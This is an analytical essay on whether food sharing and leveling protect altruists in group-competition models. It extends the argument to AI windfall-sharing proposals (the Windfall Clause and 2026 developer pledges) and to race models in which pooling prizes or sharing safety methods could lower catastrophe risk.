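None of these models shows monogamy favoring altruism the way food sharing does in Bowles's model. Henrich and colleagues do not model an altruistic trait. In their account, monogamy benefits the group directly, by reducing crime and increasing investment, whereas in Bowles's simulations leveling benefits the group only by preserving altruists. Evidence that monogamous societies are richer or safer would therefore support Henrich and colleagues' account but not Bowles's.

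Biologists connect monogamy with cooperation in other animals through kinship. Full siblings are more closely related than half-siblings, so they should have more reason to help each other. The University of Cambridge's *Humans rank between meerkats and beavers in monogamy 'league table'* (2025) compares species by the proportion of siblings who share both parents. Common chimpanzees, at 4 percent, rank far below humans. The connection between monogamy and cooperation is uncertain, however. In the simulations in Nonacs's *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (2011), helping often spread faster when females mated with several males, because a more varied brood was more likely to include a helper.

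Monogamy could be added to Bowles's condition for the spread of altruism. If a fraction m of the altruist's loss comes from having fewer wives, a limit of one wife reduces the loss from c to at most (1 − m)c. Under the main assumptions of the 2006 model, for very large groups without food sharing, an m of 1/4 would raise the largest c at which altruism can spread from 0.012 to 0.016. An m of 2/3 would be needed to match the effect of pooling two-thirds of all payoffs. A value that high seems unlikely among foragers, most of whom have only one spouse at a time.

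Socially imposed monogamy also came too late to explain the evolution of genetic altruism in the period Bowles studied. That period ended about 10,000 years ago, while Henrich and colleagues trace the roots of modern monogamous marriage to classical Greece and Rome. Socially imposed monogamy could have protected learned altruism since then, but only if people choose whom to copy by how many wives or children a man has.

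Monogamy could even work against altruists. In raiding societies, a successful fighter may gain cattle and marry sooner or more often. Suppose the risk of death in battle reduces a fighter's expected offspring by 5 percent, but extra wives offset 3 percentage points of that, leaving a net loss of 2 percent. If he were limited to one wife, he would lose the full 5 percent, and selection against fighters within the group would be two and a half times as strong.

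## When equal shares weaken a group

Sharing narrows the gap between altruists and their neighbors, but it also reduces what each person gains by bringing food home. In the 2003 simulation by Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz, sharing has only a small drawback and never makes people work less. If sharing did make people work less, it could cause a group to lose more contests than its altruists would help it win.

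### How much less people would work

Suppose a member of a group of n people produces one more unit of food. That person keeps 1 − t directly and gets back 1/n of the part that goes into the pool, for a total of

(1 − t) + t/n

When a group of 32 pools two-thirds of its food and divides the pool equally, a person keeps about 0.35 of each unit they produce, including their share of the pool. If the burden of work rises with the square of effort, a person who cares only about their own food and rest works in proportion to the fraction they keep. Everyone's effort, and the food it produces, therefore falls by about two-thirds compared with no pooling.

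The loss is smaller if people cannot easily vary how hard they work. If the burden rises with the fifth power of effort, the same sharing rule reduces work by only 23 percent.

Bowles and colleagues set the cost of sharing at ½t² per member without modeling effort, so the following comparison is not theirs. Suppose a person who keeps everything they produce makes 10 units, and the effort is as bad as losing 5 of them. If the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, sharing lowers each member's payoff, net of that burden, by 5t²(1 − 1/n)². In a large group, this is about ten times the cost in their simulation.

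In a group of 20 that pools a fifth of its food, each member loses 0.18 units instead of 0.02. To make up for this, the group's percentage of altruists must exceed that of a non-sharing rival by 18 points instead of 2. So extensive sharing could hardly have spread in the simulation if people worked only for their own food.

### Why foragers work anyway

The Ache give away most of what they catch on foraging trips and still go hunting, so they must have reasons to hunt besides the food they keep. One is prestige. If a hunter keeps 0.35 of every unit of food he brings in and gains prestige worth another 0.65, he has as much reason to hunt as he would without sharing.

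But prestige of this kind also undoes the leveling. A neighbor who brings home 2 units less because he was guarding the camp ends up with about 0.7 units less food and 1.3 units less prestige. In total he is 2 units behind, just as he would be if nobody shared. Any reward that depends only on how much food a person brings home has this effect if it helps that person raise more children.

Sanctions can avoid the problem because people can consider why someone brought home little. Campmates who know each other well can ridicule a man who slept all day and excuse one who stood guard. Insurance against bad luck gives a family a reason to stay in the pool, but it makes people work harder only if the others might exclude them for laziness.

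Models of leveling therefore have to assume both that a group shares food widely and that its members can still tell altruists from idlers. This is plausible in a camp of 20 or 30 people who see each other every day, but less so in a large society.

### Fighting for a share of the spoils

Equal shares can also weaken the incentive to fight. Gavrilets and Fortunato (2014), in *A solution to the collective action problem in between-group conflict*, model many groups that compete for a prize such as territory. A group's chance of surviving is proportional to the total effort of its members. In a typical group, the number of offspring of member i is proportional to

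1 + nBv_i − cx_i

where B is the average prize per person, v_i is the member's share of the group's prize, x_i is the member's effort and c is the cost of each unit of effort. Genes determine how much effort a person makes at each rank, and chance determines who holds which rank in each generation. Nobody punishes people who stay out of the fight.

If members divide the prize equally, the group's total effort settles at (1 + B)/c regardless of group size, so each person does less in a larger group.

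In groups of two men, with B and c both equal to 1, each man contributes 1 unit of effort when shares are equal. If one man gets 70 percent of the prize, he contributes 1.8 units and the other 0.2, so the group's total effort is still 2 units. The first man's offspring are then proportional to 0.6 and the second man's to 1.4, so the first man has only 30 percent of the offspring. If the first man's share rises to 90 percent, he contributes 2.35 units and the other man nothing, so the group fights 17 percent harder than a group with equal shares.

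The leader has fewer offspring than the free rider, but he would do even worse if he fought less, because his group would be more likely to die out. His effort is therefore not altruism in the strict sense. Gavrilets and Fortunato describe him as competing with the leaders of other groups rather than with his own group-mates.

They also ran simulations with 1,000 groups for 200,000 generations. In one run with eight men per group, the top man received 31 percent of the prize and the lowest-ranking man less than 1 percent. Only the three highest-ranking men made substantial efforts. For unrelated men and a B of 1, the model's formulas imply that these shares would produce about 60 percent more total effort than equal shares. The highest-ranking free rider does best, because he gets a good share of the prize without fighting.

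Gavrilets and Fortunato conclude that hierarchical groups would probably outcompete egalitarian ones, contrary to Bowles's account. But all the groups in their model divide the prize in the same way, so hierarchical and egalitarian groups never compete with each other. The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that each unit of effort reduces reproduction by the same amount and that a leader can keep adding effort until he has no offspring left. They expect that more members would contribute if strength or time limited him sooner. When everyone contributes, unequal shares do not increase the total contribution.

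The leader's low number of offspring reflects only the prize that groups fight over. A dominant man may take food or mates from his group-mates at other times, so he could fight hardest and still have the most children.

Some observations fit the prediction that those at the top fight most. High-ranking male chimpanzees go farther into the border zone on patrols, and among the Waorani of Ecuador the most aggressive warriors had fewer surviving children than other men. Gavrilets and Fortunato also note that first and second lieutenants had the highest death rate in the US Army during the Iraq War, but this is weaker evidence because lieutenants lead patrols under orders. Leaders do not always bear the greatest burden. De Dreu and Triki (2022) write in *Intergroup conflict* that the leaders of banded mongoose groups start fights and benefit from them far more than the rest of the group.

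By contrast, *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* (Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik, 2017) finds that egalitarian groups are, other things being equal, more likely to defeat despotic ones, even when the despotic group is stronger. In this model, the attackers win if their coalition can overpower the defenders', and each man joins a war only if he expects to gain from it. Low-ranking men in a despotic group have little to gain from a victory, so they have less reason to join. The two models differ mainly in whether a few well-rewarded men can make up for the absence of the rest.

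### When every member's effort counts

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2012), in *The effect of within-group inequality in a conflict against a unitary threat*, show how the effect of equal shares on a group's strength depends on the kind of conflict. In their model, a group defends its members' incomes against a single enemy, who takes everything if he wins. Each member decides how much to contribute to the defense, and members with larger incomes have more to lose.

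Two numbers describe the fight. The first, q, measures how much members' efforts complement each other. If q is 0, efforts simply add up, so one person can do another's share. As q becomes very large, the group becomes only as strong as its least active member. The second, a, measures how steeply the burden rises with effort. An effort x imposes a burden proportional to x^(1 + a), so if a is 0, every unit of effort is equally hard, and if a is 1, the burden is quadratic.

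In equilibrium, a member's effort is proportional to that member's share of the group's income raised to the power 1/(q + a). It follows that a more equal distribution improves the group's chance of winning if

2q + a > 1

and reduces it if 2q + a is less than 1. When efforts add up and the burden is quadratic, 2q + a is exactly 1 and inequality makes no difference. Effort is then proportional to income, so if one member gives income to another, the second member's effort rises by as much as the first member's falls.

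The table applies their formula to a group of ten and shows the group's chance of winning. In the unequal version, one member has 55 percent of the income and the other nine have 5 percent each. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the enemy's burden of effort also changes from row to row.

| Type of fight | Equal incomes | One member has 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up, constant burden (q = 0, a = 0) | 9% | 35% |
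| Efforts add up, quadratic burden (q = 0, a = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Efforts add up, steeper burden (q = 0, a = 3) | 76% | 74% |
| Efforts complement each other, quadratic burden (q = 2, a = 1) | 50% | 43% |

Inequality helps a great deal in the first row, because the richest member does all the fighting and a man with 55 percent of the income fights much harder than one with 10 percent. Gavrilets and Fortunato also assume that efforts add up and that each unit of effort is equally burdensome, so their result comes from the kind of fight that most favors hierarchy.

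Cubel and Sanchez-Pages suggest that in lobbying and small mercenary armies, one person's effort can replace another's, while secrecy and the defense of fortifications require everyone's effort. A raid by a small forager band is harder to classify. One bold man can sometimes lead a successful ambush, but he can't guard every side of a camp, and a man who already risks his life can add little more effort. For such bands, the lower rows of the table are probably more realistic than the first row, although nobody has measured q or a for them.

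Large groups also find it easier to fight when the burden of effort rises steeply. If 20 people divide a prize equally, each gains half as much as a member of a group of ten would, but twice as many people share the effort. Esteban and Ray (2001) show in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* that when each member's burden rises at least as steeply as the square of their effort, larger groups are more effective even if members must divide the prize, so equal shares in a large group need not lead to defeat.

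In the model, rich members also have a selfish reason to accept some leveling. If the group is only as strong as its weakest member, a sufficiently rich member gains by giving income to the poorest, who then has more to defend. In fights where inequality helps, poor members might improve the group's chances by giving income to the richest, but they have too little at stake for this to be worthwhile. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages find no voluntary transfers when the group's strength is the sum of its members' efforts and the burden of effort is constant or quadratic.

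Their enemy is a single actor, the group has no internal conflict over incomes, and members cannot punish anyone who holds back. With effective punishment, a group with equal incomes could win even fights of the first kind.

### Experiments on sharing the prize

Experiments show that people respond to how a prize is divided, though not always as these models predict. In *Spoils division rules shape aggression between natural groups*, Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch (2018) ran contests among members of three Ethiopian societies whose relations with each other were peaceful in some cases and violent in others. They varied whether the winners shared the prize equally. With equal sharing, people contributed more when the two societies were hostile. With unequal sharing, members due a larger share played offensively and those due a smaller one played defensively, whether or not their societies were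 hostile.

Large shares can therefore motivate some people to attack, as Gavrilets and Fortunato would expect. But hostility also raised contributions under equal sharing, so people do not fight only for their share of the prize. The experiment also suggests that members with large shares may want a fight that is not worthwhile for the rest of the group.

Competition between groups can raise effort even when members share the proceeds equally. In a public goods game, members choose how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply and divide equally, so free riders earn more than contributors in the same group. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (2008) reports that contributions rose sharply and average earnings also rose when groups competed with each other, even though this competition was only as strong as the competition within groups. The experimenters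 formed new groups every round, so members could not build up trust or punish each other later.

*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026) tests whether inequality matters more in some tasks than others. It compares sixteen treatments that vary people's initial resources, their productivity, group size and how contributions turn into rewards. Inequality could increase a group's total payoff when each contribution added the same amount, but it lowered the total when the group had to reach a threshold to get a substantial reward. These games don't model war, but the pattern resembles Cubel and Sanchez-Pages's result that inequality does less harm when one person's effort can replace another's.

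In *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), groups had to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Richer members were reluctant to give up their wealth, and groups often succeeded because poorer members gave considerably more than they thought fair. This suggests that a group should not count on its richest members to contribute the most, though it does not directly test Gavrilets and Fortunato's model, in which leaders receive a larger share of a prize that their group wins from others.

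A group can also share everyday food, such as meat or milk, and still reward its fighters. De Dreu and Triki describe how the Turkana persuade reluctant men to join a raid by promising them an attractive share of the captured cattle. This reward preserves the incentive to fight. It also offsets some of the fighters' losses, which sharing food does poorly.

Groups can have leaders without giving them much more than anyone else. Gavrilets and Fortunato mention that captains of eighteenth-century pirate ships received only twice an ordinary crew member's share. Strauss and Shizuka (2022) review animal and human studies in *The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies* and find that unequal material resources typically reduce cooperation, while unequal social influence can promote it by solving coordination problems. Some of hierarchy's advantages in war may therefore come from having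 a commander, which is compatible with nearly equal shares.

### How unequal societies spread and break apart

Unequal societies might also have spread without being better at fighting. In *The Spread of Inequality*, Rogers, Deshpande and Feldman (2011) simulated populations that live off a renewable food supply. Everyone in the egalitarian populations has equal access to food, while in the stratified ones the upper classes eat first and most deaths from hunger occur in the lower classes.

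In a constant environment, egalitarian populations were larger and more stable than stratified ones. They grew, ran short of food, shrank and eventually reached a balance. Stratified populations never stabilized, because the upper classes kept growing while food ran out. In 100 trials of each kind, stratified populations went extinct significantly more often and had more crashes, which Rogers and colleagues define as continuous declines of at least a quarter of the population.

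The results reversed when the food supply varied from year to year. Suppose a drought leaves 60 rations for 100 people, and nobody can survive on much less than a full ration. If everyone gets 0.6 rations, the whole group may die, but if 60 people take full rations, the group survives even though the other 40 die. In the simulation, egalitarian populations died out quickly in variable environments, even when they stored food.

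Rogers and colleagues then let groups send up to 65 people to empty sites when hunger, deaths or depleted resources passed a threshold. Stratified societies reached these thresholds more often, so they filled the empty sites faster in both constant and variable environments. Once every site was occupied, stratified societies lost more sites to extinction than egalitarian ones did in constant environments, but fewer in variable environments.

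This is a serious problem for Bowles's argument, because he counts droughts among the contests that altruists help a group survive. If equal sharing makes a group more likely to die in a drought, leveling could lower the group's chance of survival more than altruists raise it. The climate of the late Pleistocene was also highly variable. Judging by the simulation, this should have favored stratified groups, but many researchers think foragers of that period were fairly egalitarian.

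The simulation leaves out much of what foragers can do in a drought, such as splitting into smaller bands, moving to relatives elsewhere or having fewer children. Rogers and colleagues accept that harsh conditions may have kept Ice Age bands small and mobile, and so prevented stratification until the climate became milder. They also keep the classes in place artificially, by moving people between them every year. When they stopped moving people, the lower classes died off one by one until only one class remained, and the population became egalitarian and stable. The simulation does not include fighting, so it cannot show that stratified societies would win wars over occupied land.

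People at the bottom of an unequal society may also leave it. According to *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality* (2023), inequality evolves faster when migration is difficult, because subordinates have fewer alternatives and dominant individuals can take more from them. Leaders must offer better terms to followers who can easily join another band.

The same problem arises between allied groups. *The dynamics of cooperation, power, and inequality in a group-structured society* (Tverskoi, Senthilnathan and Gavrilets, 2021) models groups that can either keep what they produce or invest it in a joint project, such as an irrigation system. The participating groups divide the proceeds according to their political power, and each then divides its portion equally among its members, so the inequality in this model is between groups.

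A group's power in the next round depends on its resources and, to a degree ε, on the power it already has. Suppose one of two groups has 60 percent of both the resources and the power. If laws or other checks prevent powerful groups from changing the rules in their own favor, so that ε is 0, this group still has 60 percent of the power in the next round. If ε is 1, its share rises to 69 percent.

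In simulations with eight groups of ten people, all eight could cooperate as equals when ε was low. Equal groups produced a lot, but production was highest when one dominant group made an especially large effort and the other seven also took part. As ε rose, weaker groups received too little and left, until only one group remained in the project. A moderate hierarchy can therefore increase what a society produces, but only if something prevents the strongest group from taking so much that the others leave.

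### When competition favors leveling

Group competition favors leveling when winning requires effort from nearly everyone, or when a few people cannot do much more than they already do. It also favors leveling when groups depend on unrewarded sacrifices, provided the group can keep idlers working without letting them go hungry. Small bands that defend a camp together and know who is doing their share fit these conditions fairly well.

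Competition favors hierarchy when a few strong or well-equipped people can win a fight by themselves but will fight only for a large share of the prize. Hierarchy also has an advantage when shortages are severe enough that equal rations would kill everyone, or when there is empty land for hungry people to settle. These advantages shrink if followers can leave or refuse to fight.

Many groups may do best by sharing food widely but giving fighters more of the spoils. If so, a single rate t in Bowles's model cannot describe both how a group protects its altruists and how it motivates its members. A high t for food helps altruists as long as people keep working, but applying the same rate to the spoils of war can leave a group with too few people willing to fight.

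## Sharing AI windfalls among developers

A company that takes extra time to make its AI system safe may lose its lead to one that does not, much as a man who guards the camp brings home less food than his neighbors. Several proposals would make AI developers share very large profits. Whether this would protect careful developers, as food sharing protects altruists, depends on who receives the money. The main proposals would pay the public rather than rival developers.

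### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. Companies would sign before any of them had a clear prospect of such wealth. The paper's rough threshold for a windfall is annual profits of 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its illustrative donation schedule works like an income tax with rising rates.

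| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profits equaled 2 percent of gross world product would donate about a tenth of them. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06 percent of gross world product and would have owed nothing.

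Promising to share an AI windfall is cheap because any one company is unlikely to earn one. In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488 billion a year from then on. If the company has a 1 percent chance of earning that much and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, signing in 2019 has an expected cost of about $650 million. That is roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

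The money would go to "distributors," bodies that spend it to benefit humanity, for example by supporting people who lose their jobs to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues favor distributing it worldwide but leave open whether countries or individuals should get equal shares. Competing developers are not intended recipients.

O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss objections to the Clause. Governments could tax windfalls instead, which might be more legitimate, but a voluntary promise is easier to obtain and can benefit people in other countries. A company might evade the promise or become so powerful that no court could enforce it. The Clause would also leave control of advanced AI in private hands.

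Another objection is that investors would prefer companies that had not signed the Clause. A company that signs alone accepts a burden that its competitors avoid, so it resembles an altruist more than a member of a camp that shares food. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could donate shares instead of cash and still offer new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. They accept that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

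### Pledges and wealth funds in 2026

According to *The Intelligence Dividend*, a forum post by Jason, a product manager, the Clause has mostly gone unused. Developers have since made their own offers. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board can add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Together with earlier pledges by founders and employees, this would total roughly 20 percent of the company's shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

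The fund belongs to Anthropic, and the additional shares are at the board's discretion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported three days after the announcement that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. This arrangement binds Anthropic much less than a contract with an independent distributor would.

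OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports. It has also offered the US government a stake of 1 to 5 percent to start one, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a much larger public stake. The largest AI companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares, which would give a public trust half of each company, a combined stake worth an estimated $7 trillion. President Trump is exploring voluntary government stakes, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*.

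The Windfall Trust has the broader aim of providing a social safety net for people everywhere who lose work to AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*. The organization writes in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* that governments have no clear plan for large-scale economic disruption.

Critics question the motives behind these funds and their design. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies differ too much from the industries that usually finance sovereign wealth funds.

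None of these plans would pay a rival developer, and leveling depends on who receives what is shared. If an altruist with 8 baskets of food and a neighbor with 10 each put half into a pool and split it evenly, the altruist goes from having 80 percent as much as the neighbor to 89 percent. If each gave half to another camp instead, they would keep 4 and 5 baskets, and the altruist would still have 80 percent as much.

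### A race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race that developers can win by neglecting safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is "enmity." At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, while at 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

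Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it has raised the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en)

as long as this is below 1. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 percent do.

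Disaster becomes more likely if teams know their own capability or everyone's. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close race is especially dangerous. When µ is high, capability matters more than skimping on safety, which makes the race safer.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They do not consider sharing the prize, so the following calculations extend their model.

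### What losers receive

Suppose losers would otherwise get nothing, so that enmity is 1. The teams now agree to pool a fraction t of the winner's prize and divide it equally. The winner ends up with 1 − t + t/n and each loser with t/n. Dividing both by the winner's payoff, to match the scale of the original model, gives

e = (1 − t)/(1 − t + t/n)

If two teams pool two-thirds of the prize, the winner gets 2/3 and the loser 1/3, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. The table shows how this changes the probability of disaster when µ is 1.

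| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams, no pooling | Two teams, t = 2/3 | Five teams, no pooling | Five teams, t = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% | 72% |
| Their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 77% |

The drop to zero is an extreme case, because µ is just high enough for two teams with an enmity of 0.5 to choose complete safety. At µ = 0.5, the same pooling would lower the risk only from 75 to 50 percent.

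Pooling helps less with five teams because each loser receives only a fifth of the pool. Five teams would have to pool five-sixths of the prize to reduce enmity to 0.5. In Bowles's model, by contrast, pooling two-thirds of all payoffs reduces the altruist's loss by two-thirds, whatever the group's size.

Paying losers could also attract more competitors. If the promise of a share drew a third, equally capable team into the two-team race, the risk in the first row would rise from 0 to 44 percent, nearly as high as with two teams and no pooling. A pool would therefore need a rule about who can join.

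A team with a large lead would have reason to refuse to pool the prize. If capabilities are public and two teams compete, the leader always wins, and without pooling its safety level equals its lead. With a lead of 0.2, its expected payoff is 0.2. If the teams pool two-thirds of the prize, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4 and still win, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.27. With a lead of 0.8, pooling would reduce its expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.67. The leader gains from pooling only if its lead is less than two-thirds of the largest possible lead.

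O'Keefe and colleagues warn of a similar problem with the Windfall Clause, since a company that expects a windfall has less reason to sign. Timing would matter even more for an agreement to pay rivals, because the winner would be paying the companies it had beaten directly.

### When the money goes to outsiders

Suppose instead that the winner gives a fraction τ of its prize to the public and the losers still get nothing. Cutting safety by ε now brings an expected gain of (1 − τ)sε/µ and an expected loss of (1 − τ)ε/n. The factor 1 − τ cancels, so the safety level remains µ/n, even with a tax of 90 percent.

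This result assumes that a disaster destroys nothing a team values except the prize. Suppose instead that each of two teams values avoiding a disaster at 10, whoever wins, and winning the prize at another 10. A team then values its own safe victory at 20 and its rival's at 10, so enmity is 0.5. If the winner gives half of the prize to outsiders, a team values its own safe victory at 15, and enmity falls to 1/3. At µ = 0.5, this lowers the probability of disaster from 50 to 25 percent.

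A payment to the public can therefore make a race safer, without raising the loser's payoff, if it takes more from the contested prize than from what developers would keep whether they win or lose. A flat tax on everything a developer values has no effect on safety in this model.

### Prize sharing in later race models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how fast developers choose to develop AI. Each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Every lab has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth 3B. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win, but not certain to. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Gan takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the figures as illustrative.

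A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the risk of catastrophe summed over time) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The parameter κ measures how much an earlier finish helps a lab win, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. With Gan's values this threshold is 8.3 percent a month, of which competition for the prize accounts for 7.5. If all three labs had to follow a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the threshold would be only 0.25 percent.

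Gan does not include pooling, but it is easy to add to this model. If the labs pool a fraction t of the prize, each is certain to receive an equal share of that part, and they compete only for the rest. The second term becomes (1 − t)κ(N − 1)π. Sharing has the same effect here as in Bowles's model. The number of labs does not weaken this effect, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys each lab's average payoff, and pooling does not change that average.

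Pooling half of the prize is equivalent to lowering π from 0.5 to 0.25, a case for which Gan gives results. The labs then spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability research instead of 50 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. A tax that transferred two-thirds of the prize to outsiders and left B untaxed would have the same effect, but a flat tax on both the prize and B would have no effect.

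As a claim on income alone, Sanders's 50 percent stake would be close to a flat tax. The Windfall Clause would take more from the prize, because its rates rise with profits. If a lab earns 0.5 percent of gross world product without the prize and 2 percent with it, donations would lower π from 0.5 to about 0.47 and the labs' threshold for delay from 8.3 to 7.7 percent a month. Judging by Gan's other results, the probability of catastrophe would then be between 66 and 75 percent. The Clause's illustrative rates are so low that it could slow the race only a little.

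A public stake could have a larger effect through votes than through revenue. A trust that owned half of every lab would earn about the same whichever lab won, so it would have a reason to make them all slow down. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that donated shares carry no votes, which would prevent the trust from using its shares this way. Public ownership could also have the opposite effect, since a government that profits from AI may be reluctant to restrict it. The Windfall Trust mentions a similar concern about skewed government incentives.

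Gan's estimate assumes that slower development is safer because it leaves more time for safety research. How much the prize matters also depends on how dangerous the race is. Competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, but 44 percent if that probability is 25 percent. Both shares are averages of two ways of calculating them.

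Some recent experiments use a similar race. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares language models with people, a company can advance by 1 step safely or by 1.5 steps unsafely, but unsafe steps raise the risk that it will lose everything. The leader takes a prize of 100, and companies share it only if they tie. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fall behind turn to unsafe development. Guaranteeing the loser a share would give a trailing player less to gain from unsafe steps. Experimenters could test this by changing only how the prize is divided.

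Competition can also make AI safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which companies that build products on a provider's AI bear some of the losses when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for safer AI. In this model, competition among these companies generally raises the provider's investment in safety. The case for sharing a prize is therefore strongest where developers compete to be first and customers cannot easily reward them for safety.

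### Which developers form a group?

Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Gan compares the AI race with the evolution of altruism. O'Keefe and colleagues cite corporate philanthropy, sovereign wealth funds and billionaires' giving pledges as precedents, but not food sharing among foragers. The comparison has to be tested against Bowles's model, which requires a group whose members share with each other, and rival groups that it can defeat.

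If all developers form one group, a developer who takes more care than its rivals resembles an altruist, because it lowers its own chance of winning while making disaster less likely for everyone. Pooling windfalls narrows the payoff gap between this developer and its rivals, as pooling does among foragers. But no other group competes with theirs, so the between-group part of the Price equation is zero. In Bowles's model, sharing in a single isolated group would only slow the altruists' decline.

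Pooling can still make developers safer because they respond to incentives. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, each developer chooses the level of care or speed that is best for itself, and sharing changes that choice. The arithmetic is the same as in leveling, but the extra care is in the developer's own interest rather than altruistic, so it can spread without group selection.

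National blocs would be closer to Bowles's groups, since developers in one country could share with each other and compete with those in another. But altruists in Bowles's model help their group win, while careful developers in the race models tend to finish later, so a bloc that shared its profits and became more careful would be more likely to lose to a careless one. The careful bloc would gain an advantage only if a disaster harmed the careless bloc alone, and both race models assume that a disaster harms everyone.

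Sharing within blocs could also increase hostility between them. With four teams in two blocs, µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, the probability of disaster is 75 percent without pooling. If each pair pools two-thirds of the prize, a team's enmity is 0.5 toward its partner and still 1 toward the two foreign teams. The risk falls to 70 percent, compared with 62.5 percent if all four share. But if enmity toward the foreign teams rose to 1.25, the benefit of sharing within blocs would disappear. Armstrong and colleagues do not analyze enmity above 1, but they note that it would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

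Nobody knows whether sharing profits at home would make countries more hostile to each other. Experiments by Böhm and colleagues give little reason to assume it would, because people who were generous to their own side often treated outsiders fairly too. But a national wealth fund would give citizens a financial interest in their own country's developers beating foreign competitors.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, suggests that paying people in every country could reduce hostile competition for the benefits of AI. At the proposed rates, the direct effect would be tiny. Suppose the winning company donates a tenth of its profits, to be divided equally among everyone in the world. A country with a tenth of the world's population receives 1 percent of the profits if a foreign company wins. If its own company wins and the country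 keeps the undonated profits, it receives 91 percent. Its enmity is then 90/91, or 0.99.

Sharing could spread among developers through imitation, as customs spread between groups in models of cultural learning. OpenAI and Anthropic made their offers within about six months of each other, which could reflect imitation, but both companies also faced political pressure and were preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes the companies as having only begun to sketch their plans. Sharing could also die out if investors prefer companies that keep their profits. Pooling might also reduce developers' effort, though this could be an advantage if the danger is developing AI too quickly.

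Enforcing sharing would be harder among developers than in a forager camp, where the other members can jointly restrain one strong man. A developer with a decisive lead in AI might be stronger than all its rivals together. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving distributors a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. Rival developers could ask for the same protections, but an agreement among competitors to share profits would probably meet stronger objections under competition law than a joint promise to give to charity.

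Governments could make such an agreement binding, but current policy does not. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits and has no penalties. Gan expects the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

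## Sharing safety results among developers

Developers can also share what they learn about making AI safe. Any number of developers can use the same safety method, whereas prize money that goes to one is no longer available to another. Sharing a method makes safe development easier for everyone who uses it, without taking profits from anyone.

### Splitting a prize or cutting a cost

Suppose two AI developers would each earn 100 without precautions, and precautions reduce a developer's earnings by 10 through expense and delay. If only one developer takes them, it earns 90 and its rival earns 100. If the two pool half their earnings and split the pool equally, the rival gives 2.5 to the careful developer. The careful developer ends up with 92.5 and the rival with 97.5, which halves the gap to 5. If they instead share a method that halves the loss from precautions, the careful developer earns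 95 and its rival still earns 100. The gap is again 5, but their combined earnings rise from 190 to 195.

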